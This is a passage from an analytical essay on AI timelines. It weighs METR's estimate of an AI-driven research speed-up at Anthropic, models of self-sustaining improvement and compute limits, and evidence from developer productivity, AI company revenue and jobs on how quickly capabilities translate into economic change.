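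Staff reported in surveys that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the surveys would distort the growth rate less than the level. People who always exaggerate by the same amount would still notice a real rise. But enthusiasm about new models could make them exaggerate more with each survey.

METR's assessment then sharply changed the group's view. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the assessment implied a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. The assessment is the main reason they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually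 all tasks before 2028.

They reached the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
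| Use a simple model of self-improving software by Tom Davidson of Forethought | during 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures Model and keep only the futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first and third methods assume that the current pace continues, so they don't require AI to speed up research any more than it does now. Anyone who accepts that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, and that the recent trends measure progress towards automated research, therefore gets a date in 2027. Further speedups matter more for what happens after research is automated, including whether AI could surpass experts in every field within months.

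The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company and several of them use METR's estimate. Another problem is that the last method's simulated futures match a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model, which may mean that the estimate is too high. For illustration, if METR was four times as likely to arrive at 1.7 when the true speed-up was that large as when it was smaller, the probability of so large a speed-up would rise only from 4% to 14%. Lifland and colleagues think instead that their model was wrong. They may be right, but they had not yet worked out which part of it had failed.

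Research taste is the most doubtful part of the argument. In the typical future that passes the filter, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the models' weak results on METR's judgment tasks and Epoch's office tasks. Perhaps Anthropic's unreleased models were much better, or perhaps faster coding produced the speed-up without much improvement in taste. In the second case, extending the trend in taste would give too early a date.

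Simpler models have given later dates. METR's *Notes* list one by Kwa, from February 2026, that has only eight parameters and predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa published it before the evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic, so the gap between its date and those forecast nine months later could reflect new evidence as much as disagreement.

### Experiments and the supply of compute

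More labour helps only if researchers can test their ideas. Suppose a project takes five days of a researcher's work and five days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researcher's work ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days, which is 1.8 times as fast, and no uplift could make it more than twice as fast. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a tenfold uplift would make algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast.

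The difference comes from whether labour can replace compute. In the example it can't, but in practice a researcher with more time can design smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and write more efficient code. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how far such substitution goes, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. Experiments do use a great deal of compute. One estimate it cites put them at 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with 10% going to final training runs.

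METR's assessment counts against the strictest version of this limit, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that if this were true, Anthropic could hardly have doubled its pace through AI while its training compute grew as before. But Davidson finds it plausible that compute will cap the speed-up later, at several times today's pace. A doubling is weak evidence about whether there is a limit at, say, a fivefold speed-up.

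Some algorithms, like the transformer, also help most in large training runs. If many of the best remaining ideas are like this, automated researchers would need bigger data centres to find or use them. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, which is some evidence against an early limit, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

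### When the feedback would sustain itself

AI can double the pace of research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the company adds no more people or chips. They describe this condition with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient while staff and compute stay fixed. Ideas usually become harder to find, which reduces the gain from the next month's research. But the better algorithms also produce better AI, which increases that gain. Growth accelerates on its own if the monthly gain rises by more than 1% overall, and gradually fades if it rises by less.

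With a total elasticity of 0.8, doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes the next month's gain 1.74 times as large. Because the gain has grown less than efficiency has, the next doubling takes 15% longer. With an elasticity of 1.2, the gain is 2.3 times as large and the next doubling takes 13% less time. A small difference in elasticity can therefore determine whether progress slows or keeps getting faster. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers. For progress in AI research to keep getting faster, the contribution of better AI to that research would have to raise the total elasticity above 1.

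*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to express nearly the same condition. When the number is above 1, each improvement in AI's research ability adds more to future productivity than the growing difficulty of research takes away. The number does not cross 1 at any particular level of intelligence, so neither a benchmark score nor the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher would mark the crossing.

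Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI research was to self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the productivity gains that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the engineers exaggerate, the true effect is smaller. But the effect seems to be increasing, and the researchers do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

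METR's later findings do not clearly change this conclusion. dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. If the labour uplift rose from no uplift to tenfold over that year, the effect was about 8% per point, assuming the two indices have similar scales. If it rose from threefold to tenfold in the last four months, the effect was about 13% per point. So even on Cotra's high estimate of the uplift, the feedback could still be below the threshold, though not far below it.

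Davidson reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He treats METR's report as strong evidence that companies will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate without limit, and says that it "could still go either way". An earlier paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulated an economy that had fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. The simulation shows that modest automation in other sectors could be enough, because higher output pays for more research. But it assumes that software research is already fully automated, and forecasters are trying to predict when that will happen.

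An acceleration might also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results quickly, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. If the program already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Better designs for the models themselves may have no such ceiling, but they take longer to test. Progress could therefore surge while AI works through the easy optimisations, then slow once only the harder problems remain. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors list several ways an acceleration could fade, and say the evidence is not overwhelming for any of them.

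The abilities that speed up AI research may also differ from those that other work requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a narrow ability to improve algorithms, which is all the feedback loop requires, from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI could become far better at writing training code and inventing algorithms, and so improve itself rapidly on every task with a checkable result, while its ability to run a business or plan a clinical trial improved no faster than before. The speed-up measured at Anthropic is compatible with this, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

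## From capable systems to a transformed economy

If AI takes over AI research within a year or two and builds systems that match skilled people at most intellectual work, AGI will have arrived but transformative AI will not have, because companies, courts and customers will still be working much as before. Test scores, scaling curves and lab leaders' forecasts all concern what AI can do. A forecaster who uses them to date the economic transformation must also assume that it will follow soon after AI gains these capabilities.

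### The case for slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject this assumption but accept much of the rest of the argument. They call advanced AI a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of progress in capability will. They criticise both "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

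Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made the argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the title doesn't mean that AI matters little. After GPT-5 disappointed many users that summer, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone won over by the disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. It concerns what happens after an invention, so a weak model does not support it and, by the same reasoning, a record score on FrontierMath does not refute it.

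Liability causes some of the delay. A hospital that is liable for its mistakes has to check an AI model's recommendations, or wait for evidence that checking is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason for slow adoption wherever errors can do serious harm. Laws and public opinion can also hold back a technology that works. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers.

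Organisations also have to change how they work. Companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only where they also reorganised workflows, taught employees new skills and let more of them make decisions. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that little of the investment showed up in productivity statistics.

Kapoor and colleagues also claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This is good evidence that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Since late 2025, the best score on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index has risen at least as much in log-odds as the best score on FrontierMath. Their argument about institutions would still hold even if the gap closed.

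### How one slow step limits the whole

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials would still take years and would limit the overall speed-up, as waiting for experiments does in AI research. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, five to find and five to test on patients. If AI made the search ten times as fast, the drug would still take five and a half years, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Even an instant search would raise this only to 2 times. Combining the tenfold faster search with trials half as long would cut the total to three years, a speed-up of 3.3 times. Reforming the trials would therefore achieve more than any further improvement in the search, which is why Kapoor and colleagues treat finding the bottleneck as only the start of the analysis.

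If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole becomes 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | If that share goes 10 times as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Both sides can accept this formula. Sceptics point to the top row, where most jobs probably are today. People who expect short timelines point out that the ceiling rises steeply as the last slow steps disappear, so the economy could change little for years and then change quickly.

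The formula also describes how long one drug takes, not how many reach patients each year. With ten times as many candidates, companies could run more trials at once if they found the participants and the money. Far more drugs might then reach patients each year, even though each would still take five and a half years.

### Programmers write more and ship a little more

The effects of AI should appear first in software, since coding tools are its most advanced commercial use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents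 that work alone.

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, thus rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, where people still review the changes and prepare each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean not at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is only an illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

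output = (½*a*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *a* is the work arriving from AI and *h* is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. Raising *a* to 10 while *h* stays the same increases output by 26%, and raising it without limit adds almost nothing more. The gain is smaller than in the drug example because nobody moves the hours saved at the first stage to the second.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not, and a larger share of them found almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

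The 30% figure probably understates the gain somewhat, because a release with more features than before still counts as one. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for business customers or for themselves.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records on 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its goal in the tenth month. AI accounted for only part of this increase. When the researchers allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.46.

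Reviewing soon became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company responded mainly by having AI review pull requests too. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise.

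People with short timelines expect AI to do the same elsewhere, creating a bottleneck and then taking over the slow step. But counting reversals is a crude test of quality, because problems in code that nobody read closely may take years to surface. The study also counts pull requests without measuring their value to customers.

Other findings by He and colleagues fit the slow-adoption view better. Developers gained more the more they had used the tools, whereas AI users did not clearly pull ahead of non-users after any of three major model releases. That comparison is imprecise because only 36 developers were not using AI after the last release. If these findings hold more widely, a better model is not enough to raise output; people also have to learn to use it. The company also gave its staff unlimited use of the tools and wanted the experiment to succeed, so most firms would probably take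 longer than ten months.

### Revenue

Sales measure adoption more broadly. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). By the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

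OpenAI has grown less steadily. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own target. Customers may have moved to its competitors, so the pause is better evidence about OpenAI than about demand for AI.

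Together, the two companies were earning about $131 billion a year, more than four times the $30.4 billion a year that three leading AI companies were earning at the end of 2025. The industry has passed Kokotajlo's fourfold mark for shorter timelines a month before the deadline.

The result is less clear-cut than it looks, partly because an annual rate extends the revenue of a short period, sometimes a single day, to a full year. The two companies also count sales differently. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The combined total therefore rises faster when Anthropic's part of it grows. Even so, an accounting error would have to be very large to reduce growth of this kind to a doubling, which was Kokotajlo's mark for longer timelines.

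Revenue shows that customers expect AI to be worth its price, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce. Revenue is running at $131 billion a year, which is still only around 0.1% of the world's output. Even if customers gained five times what they paid, the benefit would be well under 1%.

### Jobs and growth

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November study that found the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly cut hiring rather than laid people off, and the study names AI as a possible cause.

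The timing is a problem for that explanation, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and could reliably do little that took a person more than a few minutes. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. These two changes probably explain most of the early decline. AI could still have caused some of the recent decline, and if it did, the shortfall should grow faster as agents improve.

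In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations up to 2025 using records of what people ask Claude to do. They found no detectable effect on employment in the occupations that use AI most. Real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, which they interpret as employers keeping the gains from AI. But the effect was concentrated among the lowest earners, and top earners showed none. Low-paid workers' wages had grown unusually fast just after the pandemic, and the end of that surge could have produced the same pattern without AI.

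Todd found no large effect of AI on economic output by October 2026. This is weak evidence for either side, as the bottleneck formula shows. At the end of 2025, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help. If those tasks took an average amount of time and AI made them twice as fast, output per hour would be 2.9% higher. If AI made them ten times as fast, it would be 5.4% higher. Over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, either gain averages less than two percentage points a year, and the smaller one would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

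Growth figures can also overstate how much AI has changed the economy. Building data centres adds to a country's output in the year of construction, whether or not anyone finds a good use for them. An economy could therefore grow noticeably faster because of AI investment before AI has made other industries more productive.

### Replies from people with short timelines

Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms need not delay the automation of AI research. This research happens inside a few companies whose staff build the models, choose how to use them and bear most of the consequences if an experiment fails. They don't need a licence or a customer's approval. Anthropic's programmers, for instance, handed most of their coding to AI well before most other programmers did.

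This reply is convincing for milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, but it doesn't apply to transformative AI, which depends on the rest of the economy. The laboratories also depend partly on their customers, since they need growing revenue to keep buying chips. If businesses were slow to turn AI into profit, research could slow as well.

A bolder reply is that sufficiently able systems would remove the slow steps. Today's tools require a firm to reorganise because they can do only parts of a job. A system that could do everything a remote employee does might require little more reorganisation than hiring a new colleague. If old firms adapted too slowly, new ones designed around AI could take their customers. One study found something similar on a small scale. AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect that was not statistically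 distinguishable from zero.

How much AI can speed up a step depends on why the step is slow. Code review is slow because someone has to read the code, which AI can do. Some clinical trials are slow because the disease takes years to develop. AI could shorten those only by finding a reliable substitute that regulators would accept, such as a computer simulation of the drug's effects. Other steps are slow because people want them to be. A legislature that bans AI from giving legal advice could keep the ban even when the advice improves, and rapid job losses would give it more reason to do so.

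So the reply is strongest for software, finance and other work that people do at a computer, and weakest for medicine, construction and government. It is uncertain whether the first group would be enough for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If AI made computer work almost free, the remaining work would make up most of the economy's costs and limit its growth, just as the trials limit the drug. Robots that do physical work would loosen that limit, but companies would first have to build them in large numbers.

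### What would separate the two views

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, quantifies a range of possible outcomes for 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose typical answers fitted a middle scenario in which GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030.

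Growth of 15% would settle the argument, but far too late to help anyone forecast it. Other signs should come earlier.

| What to watch through 2028 | If effects follow ability quickly | If people and organisations set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software releases and use | begin to catch up with the growth in coding | stay far behind it |
| Revenue of AI companies | goes on growing about fourfold a year | slows while models keep improving |
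| Established firms | adapt within a year or two, or lose customers to new ones | adapt slowly and keep their customers |
| Medicine and law | AI makes routine decisions alone | a person still approves each one |
| White-collar hiring | falls fastest where AI is most able | follows interest rates and the business cycle |

Revenue may be the quickest way to tell, because it cannot keep growing fourfold a year for long without the economy changing. Three more years at that rate would raise the $131 billion to over $8 trillion, or 7% to 8% of the world's current output. If growth slows well before then even though models keep improving, the slow-adoption view will look much stronger. Falling prices would make such a slowdown harder to interpret, since customers could be using far more AI without paying more for it.

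These observations are informative only where AI is already good enough at the work. If releases lag because agents still write code that needs heavy correction, the obstacle is ability rather than adoption. A fair test needs work that AI demonstrably does to a professional standard, so that any remaining delay must come from people, rules or the physical world. AI proving another famous theorem would not help decide between the views, because both sides expect more such proofs. An AI system passing the open-ended research tests of Kapoor and colleagues would not help either, although it would undermine their claim about a growing chasm.

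Repeating the study of GitHub developers would be one of the cheapest tests. Demirer and colleagues finished it in May 2026, before agents could complete a week's work. If newer agents can also review code and prepare releases, the 30% figure should rise sharply in data from 2027.
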